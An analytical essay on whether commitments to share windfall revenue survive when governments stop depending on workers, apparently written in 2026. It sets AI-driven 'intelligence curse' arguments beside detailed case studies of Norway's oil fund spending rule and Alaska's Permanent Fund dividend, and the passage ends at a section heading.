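Even a country with good institutions might not keep them. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. A government that wants more revenue therefore has a reason to build schools, maintain roads and run fair courts, which make its citizens more productive. Those citizens can then demand more because the government depends on their work.

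Oil weakens this relationship. Oil revenue does not rise when more children finish school, so a government that lives on it can neglect education and lose little. Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals but where 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. (Long wars also explain a lot of that poverty.)

Drago and Laine think AI could have the same effect on a country with a highly skilled workforce. Companies would first stop hiring junior staff and then replace more senior people as AI improved. The government would collect less tax from wages and more from AI companies. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. They would start to worry when that figure came closer to the share of revenue that comes from oil in Norway, about 30%, or Saudi Arabia, about 75%.

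Spending on people would then bring the government no financial return. Competition with other countries would make cuts to this spending more tempting, because a country that taxed AI companies to support its citizens could fall behind one that did not. Drago and Laine find a precedent in ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons could dominate everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm much larger armies, and economic inequality fell.

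A sharing rule would not solve this problem, because the government could repeal it. Suppose a government owes its citizens 10 a year, and breaking the promise would do 12 of damage: 8 from strikes and unpaid taxes, and 4 from lost votes and lawsuits. At the same weight of 0.9, the damage must be at least 11.11 for the promise to hold, so it holds. If AI takes over the work, the damage from strikes and unpaid taxes disappears. The remaining 4 is too little to sustain the promise, even though the government owes no more than before.

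#### Why it could be worse than oil

Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, while AI and robots could eventually do those jobs too. Oil also runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, but AI does not run out and keeps improving.

They see two ways to break the resource curse. A country can build institutions strong enough to manage the money for the public, as Norway did, or develop industries that depend on people's work. They want both for AI, but doubt that institutions alone would remain stable once incentives changed. They therefore want AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and they want control of it to be spread widely. They also want defences against dangers such as engineered pandemics, because fear of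 a catastrophe could lead governments to restrict control of AI to a few.

Norway is a weak test of this theory. If about 30% of its government's revenue comes from oil, about 70% comes from elsewhere, so the government still depends heavily on its people's work. Norway shows that good institutions can manage a large windfall, but not that they would survive if the government no longer needed workers.

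Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is trying to seize power. They argue that people may influence a government even more through its need for their cooperation than through voting. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and officials and judges use their own judgement. If AI replaced them, a government could keep holding elections but ignore the results in practice. AI could also help it predict and stop protests, and could make laws too complicated for people to understand. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

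In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) accept much of this argument and conclude that governments should act quickly, before they lose their reason to do so. They propose that governments charge a percentage tax on the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. Countries would collect the tax where people use the AI, so those without AI companies of their own would also receive money. The companies that supply computing power would check the token counts.

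They borrow a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood to show how quickly taxes on work could shrink. The most that a government can raise from them, as a share of the economy, is

(1−α) / (1+ε(1−α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε describes how taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 46% of the economy when α is 0.4 and about 18% when α is 0.8.

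However, the token tax has a large gap because Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses use to make other products, since taxing it could discourage investment. A law firm that replaced its clerks with AI would pay no tax on the tokens it used, so the tax would miss much of the automation that worries them. Passing the tax early also would not stop a later government from repealing it. Irwin and colleagues also oversimplify the evidence from oil states when they write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine cite research in which Oman is a leading example of an oil state that built a welfare system.

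#### Votes, courts and unrest

Supporters of sharing can reply that governments also need to stay in power. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies are often afraid to cut their pensions. People who had lost their wages would depend even more on a public payment, so a government that cut it might lose far more votes than it would now. In the example above, the damage to the government from lost votes and lawsuits would have to rise from 4 to 11.11 for it to keep its promise without any threat from workers. Courts could add to that damage by ordering the government to pay, and fear of unrest could also discourage cuts, even where elections are weak.

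Drago and Laine accept that some Gulf monarchies spent more on their people when they feared revolt. But a ruler who made concessions under threat could withdraw them later, and Drago and Laine expect surveillance and drones to make revolt much harder. They also concede that culture and institutions change slowly and that incentives do not determine everything.

The comparison with pensioners is also limited, because today's pensioners live among workers who pay taxes and expect pensions of their own. A country without work would have no such group. Votes and court orders also matter only if officials and security forces obey them. The supporters' reply is strongest for the period before AI has replaced those people, which is also when a government would have to create any protections meant to last.

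### What the two sides disagree about

These objections stem from a disagreement about whether sharing rules bind governments at all. A government that follows a spending limit when it does not want to spend more is weak evidence that they do. Supporters need cases in which a government wanted the money and had the power to take it, but did not.

Oil funds also depend on the people who benefit being able to defend their share. If politicians can cut a popular payment and still win elections, an AI dividend would offer less protection than supporters hope.

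The intelligence curse depends on whether governments become less accountable when their revenue comes from sources other than taxes on citizens. If oil has this effect even in established democracies, American institutions are little reassurance. If oil mainly helps existing autocrats stay in power, the danger to a democracy is smaller.

Finally, AI revenue may not behave like oil revenue. Hoover's essay stresses that AI's value depends on continued innovation by private companies, which might invest less or move abroad if a government took too much. AI companies may also need customers with money to spend, which would give them a reason to care about ordinary people's incomes. Drago and Laine doubt this will last, because they think much of the economy could eventually consist of trade between companies and governments.

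## Norway: does a spending limit hold when no court enforces it?

Each year Norway's government takes money out of the country's oil fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, to help pay for public services. Over time these withdrawals should match the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government puts at 3% a year. If the fund earns that return and the government spends no more than that, the savings keep their purchasing power for later generations.

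No court enforces this limit. The government announced it in a 2001 white paper to Parliament, and *Statens pensjonsfond utland og finanspolitikk på mellomlang sikt* (2025), by the Finance Ministry economists Tölö, Torstensen and Krogh, treats it as a flexible guideline. Parliament approves each withdrawal in the annual budget, and could approve 5% by the same vote as 3%. A government that overspent would break no law, so only voters, rival parties or the economic consequences could deter it.

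### How Norway came to save its oil money

Few officials expected an oil fund to work. In *Handlingsregelen 25 år*, Skjæveland (2026) recalls that a government committee in 1983 would not assume that politicians could leave such savings alone, and that the Finance Ministry's staff shared its doubts. Skjæveland, who later led the group that drafted the spending limit, writes that Norway spent its oil revenue before earning it from 1975 to 1980, and roughly as it came in for the next twenty years.

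Parliament nevertheless passed a law creating the fund in 1990. Ministry officials wrote the terms so that money was unlikely to reach the fund, because oil revenue first had to cover the deficit in the rest of the budget. In 1992 the ministry put that deficit at 12% of gross domestic product (GDP), after adjusting for oil, interest and the business cycle. Sweden's deficit during its debt crisis was 13%. At the time, the ministry projected that the fund would never receive anything.

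Skjæveland suspects that this helped, because nobody was fighting over the money and the drafters could work in peace. They set principles that Norway still follows. The fund invests only abroad, it has no spending programme of its own, and the state does not borrow to pay for its budget while the fund has money. Skjæveland's explanation is one insider's guess, but it supports the Windfall Clause's idea of getting AI companies to pledge money before any of them has made windfall profits.

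The fund received its first money in 1996. It held 47.6 billion kroner (NOK) that year and NOK 386.4 billion in 2000, according to Statistics Norway's magazine Samfunnsspeilet (2002). By then oil revenue was rising fast, and well-known economists were telling the ministry to spend some of it. The law set rules for paying money into the fund, but nobody had decided how much the government should withdraw.

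Skjæveland's group worked on that question in secret during the second half of 2000, under Jens Stoltenberg's first government. Officials had to convince ministers that spending more oil money was safe. This was harder than one might expect, because the ministers remembered the crisis that began in the late 1980s, when unemployment tripled and Norway's three largest banks failed. Stoltenberg also sought the main trade union confederation's agreement, because the plan came with an inflation target that would change how unions and employers set wages.

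The government published the rule on 29 March 2001. It set the limit at 4%, which was the expected return at the time and close to what Norway was already spending. Officials had first called it a "chalk line", but dropped the name because chalk is too easy to rub out. Siv Jensen, a finance minister from the right-wing Progress Party, lowered the limit to 3%, starting with the 2018 budget. This reduced what the government could spend each year by tens of billions of kroner.

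### How the money moves

The original 2026 budget proposal shows how the system works. The figures come from the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, and a dollar was worth about 9.7 kroner.

1. The state expected NOK 557.4 billion from petroleum, through taxes, its own shares in oil and gas fields, and dividends from Equinor. It would spend NOK 36.1 billion on its petroleum activities and put the remaining NOK 521.3 billion into the fund.
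2. The fund would invest that money in foreign assets, mainly shares and bonds.
3. The rest of the budget would bring in NOK 1,712.2 billion and cost NOK 2,164.5 billion. The gap, NOK 452.2 billion after rounding, is the non-oil deficit.
4. The government would transfer NOK 452.2 billion from the fund to close the gap. The fund would therefore gain NOK 69.1 billion, plus whatever its investments earned.

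Investing abroad prevents politicians from using the fund as a second budget. If the fund could build factories in Norway, people whose projects were rejected in the ordinary budget could apply to it instead, and the effect on the economy would be the same as that of higher public spending. Skjæveland thinks many other oil states, including rich ones in the Middle East, have made the mistake of letting their funds invest at home.

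The restriction on borrowing matters just as much, because without it a government could respect the limit on withdrawals and borrow whatever else it wanted. Although the 3% limit is only a guideline, Parliament has since blocked the easiest way around it by strengthening the fund law to forbid borrowing for budget spending while there is money in the fund.

Oil and gas prices jumped after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Norway's expected net petroleum income for the year rose from NOK 521.3 billion to NOK 685.6 billion. The revised budget in May, summarised in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Preserving Norway’s strong foundation in a turbulent world* (2026), raised the net addition to the fund from NOK 69.1 billion to NOK 219.1 billion. But planned spending of fund money, on the measure used for the limit, fell slightly from the level Parliament had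 adopted.

Saving a windfall first makes it less tempting to spend. An extra NOK 164 billion of oil income adds the same amount to the fund but only 3% of that, about NOK 5 billion, to the permitted yearly withdrawal. Politicians who wanted to spend more of the windfall in 2026 would have had to abandon the rule openly.

### What the limit measures

The government compares the structural non-oil deficit, not the actual transfer, with the 3% limit. This deficit measures how far spending exceeds non-oil revenue, adjusted for the business cycle. If a recession cuts tax receipts by 20 and adds 5 to unemployment benefits, the actual deficit grows by 25 without any decision to spend more. The structural deficit excludes this increase, so the government does not have to cut services during the recession to meet its limit.

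For 2026 the ministry made these adjustments:

| Item | NOK billion |
|---|---|
| Non-oil deficit | 452.2 |
| Unusually high interest income and transfers from the central bank | +19.4 |
| Special accounting matters | +94.2 |
| Unusually high taxes and low unemployment benefits | +13.6 |
| Structural non-oil deficit | 579.4 |

The accounting item is so large because Norway changed how employers pay over the tax they withhold from wages. The last payment under the old system and nearly a full year of payments under the new one both fell in 2026, which made the budget look healthier than it was. Based on the ministry's assumed fund value of NOK 20,500 billion, the actual transfer was 2.2% of the fund and the structural deficit was 2.8%. The 3% limit would have allowed NOK 615 billion.

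The ministry that prepares the budget also makes these adjustments, which require judgement. But in each year from 2024 to 2026, they made spending look higher than the actual transfer, so the ministry was not using them to hide overspending.

The limit also applies over time and not to each year. A government may spend more in a recession, and if the fund suddenly shrinks, it may adjust over several years. The danger is that governments find it easier to raise spending than to cut it. Tölö and his colleagues model this with a simple formula. Leaving out inflation, underlying spending S in year t is

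Sₜ = wSₜ₋₁ + (1−w) × 2.7% × Fₜ

where F is the value of the fund and w is the weight on last year's spending. They set w at 0.5 when the fund's value calls for more spending and at 0.8 when it calls for less.

If a fund of 1,000 pays out 27 and then grows to 1,200, the new target is 32.4, and spending rises halfway there in the first year, to 29.7. If the fund instead shrinks to 800, the target is 21.6, but spending falls only to 25.9, which is 3.2% of what remains. Spending is still slightly above 3% of the fund in the third year. Tölö and colleagues also assume an economic crisis about once every ten years. Together, the uneven adjustment and the crises add about 0.3 percentage points to the average withdrawal, so a government that wants to average 3% should spend about 2.7% in normal times. The ministry uses the same figure.

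### The record since 2001

Norway broke its new limit almost immediately, and stayed above it for four years. The Norwegian government's *Strukturelt oljekorrigert underskudd målt som andel av Statens pensjonsfond utland* gives these withdrawals, measured by the structural deficit:

| Year | Limit | Withdrawal | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 4% | 5.4% | Yes |
| 2003 | 4% | 6.6% | Yes |
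| 2004 | 4% | 5.2% | Yes |
| 2005 | 4% | 4.6% | Yes |
| 2006 | 4% | 3.1% | No |
| 2007 | 4% | 2.5% | No |
| 2008 | 4% | 2.7% | No |
| 2009 | 4% | 4.2% | Yes |
| 2010 | 4% | 3.9% | No |
| 2011 | 4% | 3.1% | No |
| 2012 | 4% | 3.4% | No |
| 2013 | 4% | 3.3% | No |

The 2009 breach was small and brief, and it came during the financial crisis, when the rule allowed extra spending. Skjæveland writes that in nearly all the budgets of the past ten years, the government proposed spending between 2.5% and 2.8% of the fund. The exceptions were the pandemic years, when the non-oil deficit rose by more than 4% of mainland GDP, which excludes the oil industry. The fund was worth a little over three times mainland GDP in 2020, so the increase equaled more than 1% of the fund, enough to push a normal withdrawal well past 3%.

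Planned and actual spending in recent years are close as percentages. The 2024 plan comes from that year's revised budget, as reported in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Venstre vil ha strengere handlingsregel*. The 2025 and 2026 plans are the budgets Parliament adopted.

| Year | Planned withdrawal | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | NOK 419 billion (2.7%) | NOK 412.3 billion (2.6%) |
| 2025 | NOK 492.3 billion (2.7%) | NOK 510.6 billion (2.6%) |
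| 2026 | NOK 584 billion (2.8%) | NOK 579 billion (2.7%) |
| 2027 | NOK 608.4 billion (2.7%) | NOK 615.8 billion (about 2.7%) |

In 2025 the government spent NOK 18 billion more than Parliament had first approved, after the parties agreed to increase support for Ukraine. The percentage of the fund it spent still fell, because the fund had started the year larger than expected.

The 2027 plan is the government's October 2026 proposal (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026). On 25 November, Labour and three other parties announced a deal that would add NOK 7.4 billion. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026), the deal includes cheaper diesel, a monthly public transport pass for NOK 499 in every county, and better dental cover for people over 75.

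These negotiations are useful evidence because the politicians involved want more money and have the votes to take it. The Local's *Cheaper transport and dental care* (2025) reports that the 2026 budget, negotiated a year earlier, needed the support of five parties, and that the smaller ones won significant changes in a deal that averted a possible government crisis. The adopted budget used about NOK 4.5 billion more fund money than the government had proposed, but it could have used another NOK 31 billion without exceeding the 3% limit. The unused amount is larger still for 2027. The fund was worth nearly NOK 23,000 billion in October 2026, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *Četiri milijuna kruna po stanovniku* (2026), and 3% of that is close to NOK 690 billion.

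### Attempts to get around the rule

Politicians and companies have tried more often to exempt spending from the limit than to break it. Skjæveland lists proposals to exempt investment and to create a separate budget for money spent abroad, on the grounds that spending abroad would not overheat the Norwegian economy. Some wanted to classify the cost of a lost navy frigate and new government offices as financial transactions, which do not count towards the deficit. Oil companies wanted their carbon tax to pay for climate measures in their own industry, which would have used the money before it reached the fund. Others suggested selling gas to Europe at a discount, or setting aside part of the fund to rebuild Europe after the war in Ukraine.

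Such exemptions would have let the government keep its official limit while saving less. Skjæveland calls many of the purposes good, but wants them to compete with all other spending in the ordinary budget.

The fund's investments have faced similar pressure. One proposal was for the fund to invest alongside Norwegian companies expanding abroad, and another was to split its management between Oslo and Trondheim. The fund stays close to broad market indexes, which Skjæveland thinks has helped to keep politics out. A manager who buys a little of nearly everything can easily justify refusing requests for special treatment.

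### A fixed percentage of a growing fund

The limit has held as a percentage, but the amount of money it allows the government to spend has grown greatly. Tölö and his colleagues report that fund money paid for 3% of the state budget in 2001 and about 27% in 2026. Annual spending of fund money rose from 2.6% of the mainland economy in 2002 to 12.6% in 2026.

This means that Norwegian politicians have rarely had to choose between the rule and a bigger budget. It does not mean the promise to future generations failed, because a bigger fund can support more spending without losing value, and people living today are also supposed to benefit.

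Norway's Liberal Party argues that the limit no longer restrains anyone. Its deputy leader, Sveinung Rotevatn, said in 2024 that the fund had become so large that spending 3% would be irresponsible, and that even 2.7% would make spending grow quickly. According to Teknisk Ukeblad, the party wants to lower the limit to 2.5% and add a rule that fund money may cover at most 25% of state spending. Under the original 2026 proposal, the 2.5% limit would have required about NOK 67 billion in spending cuts or higher taxes, and the 25% cap about NOK 38 billion.

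The rule was supposed to make governments spend more in bad times and less in good ones. *Gjenopprett oljefondets funksjon* (2025), by the Conservative Party's youth wing, Unge Høyre, contends that they no longer do. Recent figures partly support this. Spending of fund money rose from 9.9% of the mainland economy in 2024 to 12.6% in 2026, while registered unemployment was about 2%. The ministry replies that its models show a roughly neutral effect on the economy in 2026. Part of the increase also went to Ukraine, and money spent there does little to raise prices in Norway. Still, a government that raises spending this much when unemployment is low will find it harder to do more in a recession.

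Skjæveland defends the rule but concedes that wealth may have weakened the will to reform. No other country has as many people on sick pay or as large a share on disability benefits, and several countries have overtaken Norway in the share of people who work. The critics' case is weaker on productivity, which grew faster in Norway than in the United States in the 1990s and has mostly kept pace with other countries since. In any case, a limit on withdrawals cannot ensure that a government spends the money well.

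The case against a stricter or more elaborate rule is mainly political. Two former finance ministers, Karl Eirik Schjøtt-Pedersen of Labour and Per Kristian Foss of the Conservatives, told a government commission in 2014 that the rule worked because it was simple, and warned against complicating it. Skjæveland adds that tying spending to the size of the fund helps politicians resist pressure to spend when the fund rises. They can let spending grow a little and cite the percentage as the reason to stop there. The Liberals' 25% cap would weaken that link, because once the cap applied, growth in the fund would no longer permit more spending.

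### Why governments have complied

Rising markets and oil income explain a lot, especially the return to compliance after 2003. Norges Bank's *Det strukturelle, oljekorrigerte underskuddet og 4 prosent av Statens pensjonsfond utland* puts the 2003 limit at NOK 38 billion in 2016 prices and actual spending at NOK 62.1 billion. The government was already over the limit in 2002, when it spent NOK 53.9 billion, and went further over it in 2003.

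Norway got back under the limit mostly because the fund grew. According to Norges Bank's *Strukturelt oljekorrigert budsjettunderskudd som andel av trendBNP for FastlandsNorge*, the withdrawal fell from 6.5% of the fund in 2003 to 3.1% in 2006, but only from 2.9% to 2.6% of the mainland economy. If it had stayed at 2.9% of the mainland economy, the withdrawal in 2006 would have been about 3.5% of the fund, still below the 4% limit.

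Rising markets do not explain why governments later chose to take less from the fund than they could. The original 4% limit would have allowed NOK 820 billion in 2026, about NOK 240 billion more than the government proposed. A government that wanted to spend as much as possible would have kept that limit, or at least spent up to the lower one that replaced it.

One reason for restraint may be that overspending would hurt living voters too. Norway is a small economy, and a sudden increase in public spending would raise prices. The central bank, which has targeted inflation since 2001, would then raise interest rates. It raised its rate to 4.25% in May 2026, and the government gave high inflation as a reason for avoiding a more expansionary budget. Higher prices and interest rates would follow overspending within a year or two, so they could deter even voters who don't care about people not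 yet born. This effect would be much weaker in a country where the same payments were small compared with the economy.

Agreement between the parties also helps the rule hold, though they did not negotiate it together. Parliament's finance committee learned of it only a couple of hours before publication. Since then, finance ministers from five parties, from the Socialist Left to the Progress Party, have followed it. When Kristin Halvorsen of the Socialist Left took office, she promised the ministry's top official that she would follow the rule, though she could not promise to love it.

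The simple number probably made this agreement easier to keep. Politicians explained the rule by comparing the fund to a forest from which Norway would cut only each year's growth. Anyone can compare 2.7 with 3, so an opposition party can point out a breach without explaining how the ministry calculates a structural deficit, which makes breaking the rule politically riskier.

The role of trust is harder to assess. The unions had already agreed to hold back wages after the earlier crisis, and they accepted the new system in 2001. Such cooperation would be difficult to create by passing a rule, and it fits Holden's view that Norway had good government before it had a fund. But Norway had trust, the memory of the crisis and agreement between the parties all at once, and one country's history is not enough to tell which of them was necessary.

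The hardest test of the spending limit would be a large, lasting fall in the fund's value, which has not happened yet. During the financial crisis and the pandemic, oil income and a weaker krone offset some of the losses, markets recovered quickly, and the fund ended each crisis larger than it began. The formula's slow rate of adjustment after a fall is therefore an assumption about what politicians would do, without a Norwegian example to support it.

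Even without a crash, budgets will be tighter over the next decade. After paying for defence and the growing costs of pensions and an ageing population, the government had about NOK 15 billion of new money a year from 2011 to 2019. The ministry expects about NOK 3 billion a year from 2025 to 2033. Politicians will have to pay for most new promises by cutting other spending or raising taxes, which makes it more tempting to spend the unused part of the 3%.

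### From oil prices to technology shares

The fund is now worth more than five times as much as Norway's remaining oil and gas. Its investments matter more to the budget than the oil price does. In 2025 they earned about 15%, or NOK 2,400 billion, although a stronger krone offset nearly half of that gain, according to European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management*. Norway deposited a net NOK 184 billion of oil money that year.

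Some of this growth depends on AI. The fund's benchmark is 70% shares, and the fund owns on average about 1.5% of the world's listed companies. A 1.5% stake in a $5 trillion company would be worth $75 billion. Like any index fund, it holds more technology stocks as those companies make up more of the market. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Revidert nasjonalbudsjett 2026* (2026) attributes part of that spring's recovery in share prices to investors' faith in technology, and warns that the fund's value could fall suddenly and sharply.

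If technology companies made up a quarter of the fund's shares and lost half their value, a fund of NOK 21,258 billion, its size at the start of 2026, would lose about NOK 1,860 billion, or nearly 9%. The government could keep spending NOK 579 billion a year from the fund, because that would still be just under 3% of what remained. But a technology crash would probably pull down other shares too. If the whole fund lost 30%, the same spending would be 3.9% of it, and returning to 3% would take about NOK 133 billion a year in cuts or new taxes, which is about 6% of everything the state spends outside the petroleum sector.

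## Alaska: do yearly payments create voters who defend them?

Alaska saves part of its oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund and pays every eligible resident an equal dividend each autumn. Jay Hammond, governor from 1974 to 1982, expected recipients to protect the fund by voting against politicians who put it at risk.

So far the savings have done better than the payments. The fund held $91.9 billion in mid-2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). That year's payment was $1,200, about a third of what the formula in state law would have given.

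### What voters approved in 1976

Alaska's constitution originally barred lawmakers from reserving tax revenue for a particular purpose. The framers thought such commitments took control of spending away from the legislature and the governor, according to *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (Winfree 2017), the state supreme court's opinion in a later case over the dividend. Voters made an exception in 1976, the year before oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska pipeline. Supporters wanted to save for the future and keep politicians from wasting the oil money.

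The amendment puts at least 25% of certain mineral revenues into the fund. These are royalties and the proceeds of royalty sales, rent on leases, the bonuses that companies pay for drilling rights, and the state's share of federal mineral revenue. Taxes on oil production are excluded. An earlier version, introduced at Hammond's request, included them but saved only 10%. If the state collected $1 billion in royalties and $1 billion in production taxes, Hammond's version would save $200 million and the final version would save at least $250 million. Norway, by comparison, saves all its net petroleum revenue before withdrawing anything.

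The state may invest the principal, which is the money paid in, but can't spend it without another constitutional amendment. The income from those investments has much weaker protection, because the original amendment sends it to the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law". Since 1982 the income has gone into a separate account, now called the earnings reserve. According to a legal memo published by the Alaska Legislature, lawmakers may appropriate any amount from it each year.

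The measure that voters approved in 1976 did not include a dividend. The chairs of two House committees listed a dividend as one possible use of the income, alongside adding to the principal, and wanted to leave the choice to future legislatures. Days before the vote, Hammond told newspaper readers that the income would be available for general spending.

### From length of residence to equal shares

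Hammond's case for dividends is that they make residents notice when the legislature spends savings. Suppose lawmakers take $65 million from the fund's income to build a road. The contractor gains a great deal and lobbies for it, while the cost is spread thinly across all residents. If the same $65 million comes out of dividends for 650,000 people, each of them sees their payment fall by $100. The contractor still has more at stake than any single resident, but the residents now have a reason to object.

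Alaska's legislature first created a dividend in 1980, which would give every adult $50 for each year of residence since statehood in 1959. Someone who had lived there since statehood would get $1,050, and someone who had lived there for one year would get $50. Two recent arrivals sued, and in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) the United States Supreme Court ruled that the plan violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

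Instead, the state paid everyone $1,000 in 1982. The ruling probably helped Hammond's project. Under the 1980 plan, newcomers would have had little to lose if politicians cut the payments, and longtime residents would have had to defend a privilege. With equal payments, almost anyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year has the same stake, and a couple with three children has five times the stake of a single adult.

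### The formula

The law calculates the dividend in three steps, which have changed little since 1982:

1. Add up the fund's net income for the last five fiscal years and take 21% of the total. This is the income available for distribution.
2. Move half of that amount from the earnings reserve to a separate dividend account.
3. Divide the money in the dividend account by the number of eligible residents.

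If N₁ to N₅ are the five years of net income and P is the number of eligible people, each person receives, before administrative costs,

0.5 × 0.21 × (N₁ + N₂ + N₃ + N₄ + N₅) / P.

An average year's income is 20% of five years' income, so taking 21% is slightly more than taking one average year's income. The dividend therefore gets slightly more than half of that average. The amount in the first step can't exceed the latest year's net income plus the balance of the earnings reserve.

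For 2016, the legislature appropriated an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends. The formula sets dividends at half of 21% of five-year net income, which implies net income of about $12.97 billion over the five years. Each of the roughly 680,000 recipients would have received about $2,000.

Averaging over five years smooths the payments. An extra $1 billion of income in one year adds $105 million to the dividend total in each of five years, or about $160 a person if 650,000 people qualify. But dividends also depend on when the fund's managers sell, because the definition of income in LegalFix's *Sec. 37.13.140. Income* (2019) excludes unrealized gains and losses. If the fund buys shares for $100 million and they rise to $150 million, the $50 million gain raises future dividends only once the managers sell, even though selling doesn't make the fund any richer.

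### How politicians got access to the money

For a long time politicians were afraid to use the fund's income for the state budget. In September 1999 they held a nonbinding referendum on whether to use part of it to help balance the budget, after paying dividends and protecting the fund from inflation. About 83% voted no, and the state kept paying dividends under the formula for another sixteen years.

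Oil prices then fell from above $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in early 2016, leaving the state with a deficit of billions of dollars. In June 2016, Governor Bill Walker, an independent, vetoed about half of that year's dividend money, cutting it from $1.362 billion to $695.65 million. Residents received $1,022 each.

Overriding the veto required the votes of 45 of the 60 legislators, or three-quarters. They met in July but never held the vote. By not voting, they avoided telling their constituents which side they were on, though under Hammond's theory they should have rushed to defend the dividend in an election year.

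State senator Bill Wielechowski and former legislators Rick Halford and Clem Tillion sued. They argued that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" allowed the legislature to commit the fund's income to dividends permanently. If so, the formula would move the money automatically, with no yearly appropriation for a governor to veto.

The state supreme court rejected this in August 2017. It read the amendment as making an exception for money going into the fund but not for income coming out. The disputed words let the legislature keep the income outside the general fund, such as in the earnings reserve, until it decided how to spend it. The court also found no evidence in the ballot summary, the newspapers or Hammond's column that voters in 1976 had meant to give lawmakers such a large new power. It concluded that the dividend must "compete for annual legislative funding just as other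 state programs".

Legislators had appropriated the dividend money every year since 1982, apparently to avoid this constitutional problem. As long as they followed the formula, hardly anyone had reason to care whether the law required them to. After the ruling, Wielechowski's side complained that governors and legislatures could now ignore a mandatory law, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*.

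The ruling weakened the dividend's defenders. If the formula had moved the money automatically, they would only have needed to block changes to it. Now they need the House, the Senate and the governor to agree on a payment every year, and any one of the three can keep it small.

### The 2018 draw

In 2018 the legislature gave the government a regular share of the fund's earnings through a percent-of-market-value draw. FindLaw's *Alaska Statutes Title 37. Public Finance § 37.13.140. Income* sets the draw at 5% of the fund's average market value over the first five of the last six fiscal years. If the fund was worth $70, $72, $74, $76, $78 and $90 billion at the end of six successive years, the average of the first five is $74 billion and the draw is $3.7 billion.

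Leaving out the latest year lets lawmakers know well in advance how much money they will have. But if the final figure in that example had been $60 billion instead of $90 billion, the next draw would still be $3.7 billion, over 6% of what was left.

The draw changed the fund's purpose. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, it sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue that lawmakers can spend as they like. The law limits the size of the draw but does not set how to divide it between dividends and services. The old dividend formula is also still in the law, one subsection above the draw. A dividend under that formula would cost $2.4 billion, or 63% of a $3.8 billion draw, while a $1,000 dividend costs $674 million, or about 18%.

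Neither rule can bind the legislature, since an appropriation can depart from both. Yet since the draw began, lawmakers have generally kept to it and have not paid the formula dividend. One likely reason is that overdrawing the fund would leave less money for every later budget, including those the same legislators hope to write, while cutting the dividend costs the budget nothing.

### What residents have received

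| Year | State election | Payment | Energy relief included in payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Yes | $1,022 | – |
| 2017 | No | $1,100 | – |
| 2018 | Yes | $1,600 | – |
| 2019 | No | $1,606 | – |
| 2020 | Yes | $992 | – |
| 2021 | No | $1,114 | – |
| 2022 | Yes | $3,284 | $662 |
| 2023 | No | $1,312 | – |
| 2024 | Yes | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | No | $1,000 | – |
| 2026 | Yes | $1,200 | $200 |

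In 2016, the payment was about half of the formula amount. In 2026, it was about a third, or 27% without the energy relief. The 2025 dividend was the lowest ever after inflation, according to Sabbatini in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget*. It was $1,000, the same as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled since then.

Payments have tended to be higher in election years, averaging $1,633 against $1,226 in other years, but without 2022 the election-year average falls to $1,303. Payments rose in four of the six election years and three of the five others, a small difference. The three energy relief payments are more suggestive because they all came in election years. But oil prices jumped in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine and again in 2026 during the war with Iran, so lawmakers had both more money and a reason to distribute it in those years.

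### How the 2026 payment became $1,200

Governor Mike Dunleavy's December 2025 budget included a formula dividend of about $3,650 and a $1.5 billion deficit. Covering the deficit would have used up more than half of the Constitutional Budget Reserve, a savings account separate from the Permanent Fund. The House voted for a $1,500 dividend and the Senate for $1,000. In May, a committee of three members from each chamber settled on $1,000 plus $200 of energy relief.

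Spending from the budget reserve normally takes a three-quarters vote in each chamber, or 30 of 40 representatives and 15 of 20 senators. A balanced budget needs only a simple majority. Six senators can therefore block a dividend that depends on the reserve, even if every other legislator wants it.

The negotiators expected a surplus of $40 million, enough to raise each payment by about $60. Restoring the House's $1,500 dividend would have cost $318 million more than the Senate's $1,000. Senator Lyman Hoffman, co-chair of the Senate Finance Committee, said lawmakers could not spend money they did not have and that a larger dividend would have required the three-quarters vote.

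That choice was political as well as arithmetic. Legislators could have raised taxes or, by a simple majority, exceeded the 5% draw from the earnings reserve. Oil was selling for about $116 a barrel that week, well above the $75 that the budget assumed, and Hoffman expected the surplus to grow. A windfall that large would once have been an obvious reason to pay a bigger dividend, but the negotiators budgeted cautiously and added only $200.

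Alaska Native News' *Governor Dunleavy Signs FY 2027 Budget* (2026) reported that Dunleavy signed the budget in June. The Cordova Times' *$1,200 PFDs coming beginning Oct. 1* (2026) confirms that the amount did not change afterwards and reports nearly 600,000 recipients. The first payments went out a month before the November elections, so the 2027 dividend will be the first that the new governor and legislature have a say over.

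### Did voters protect the fund?

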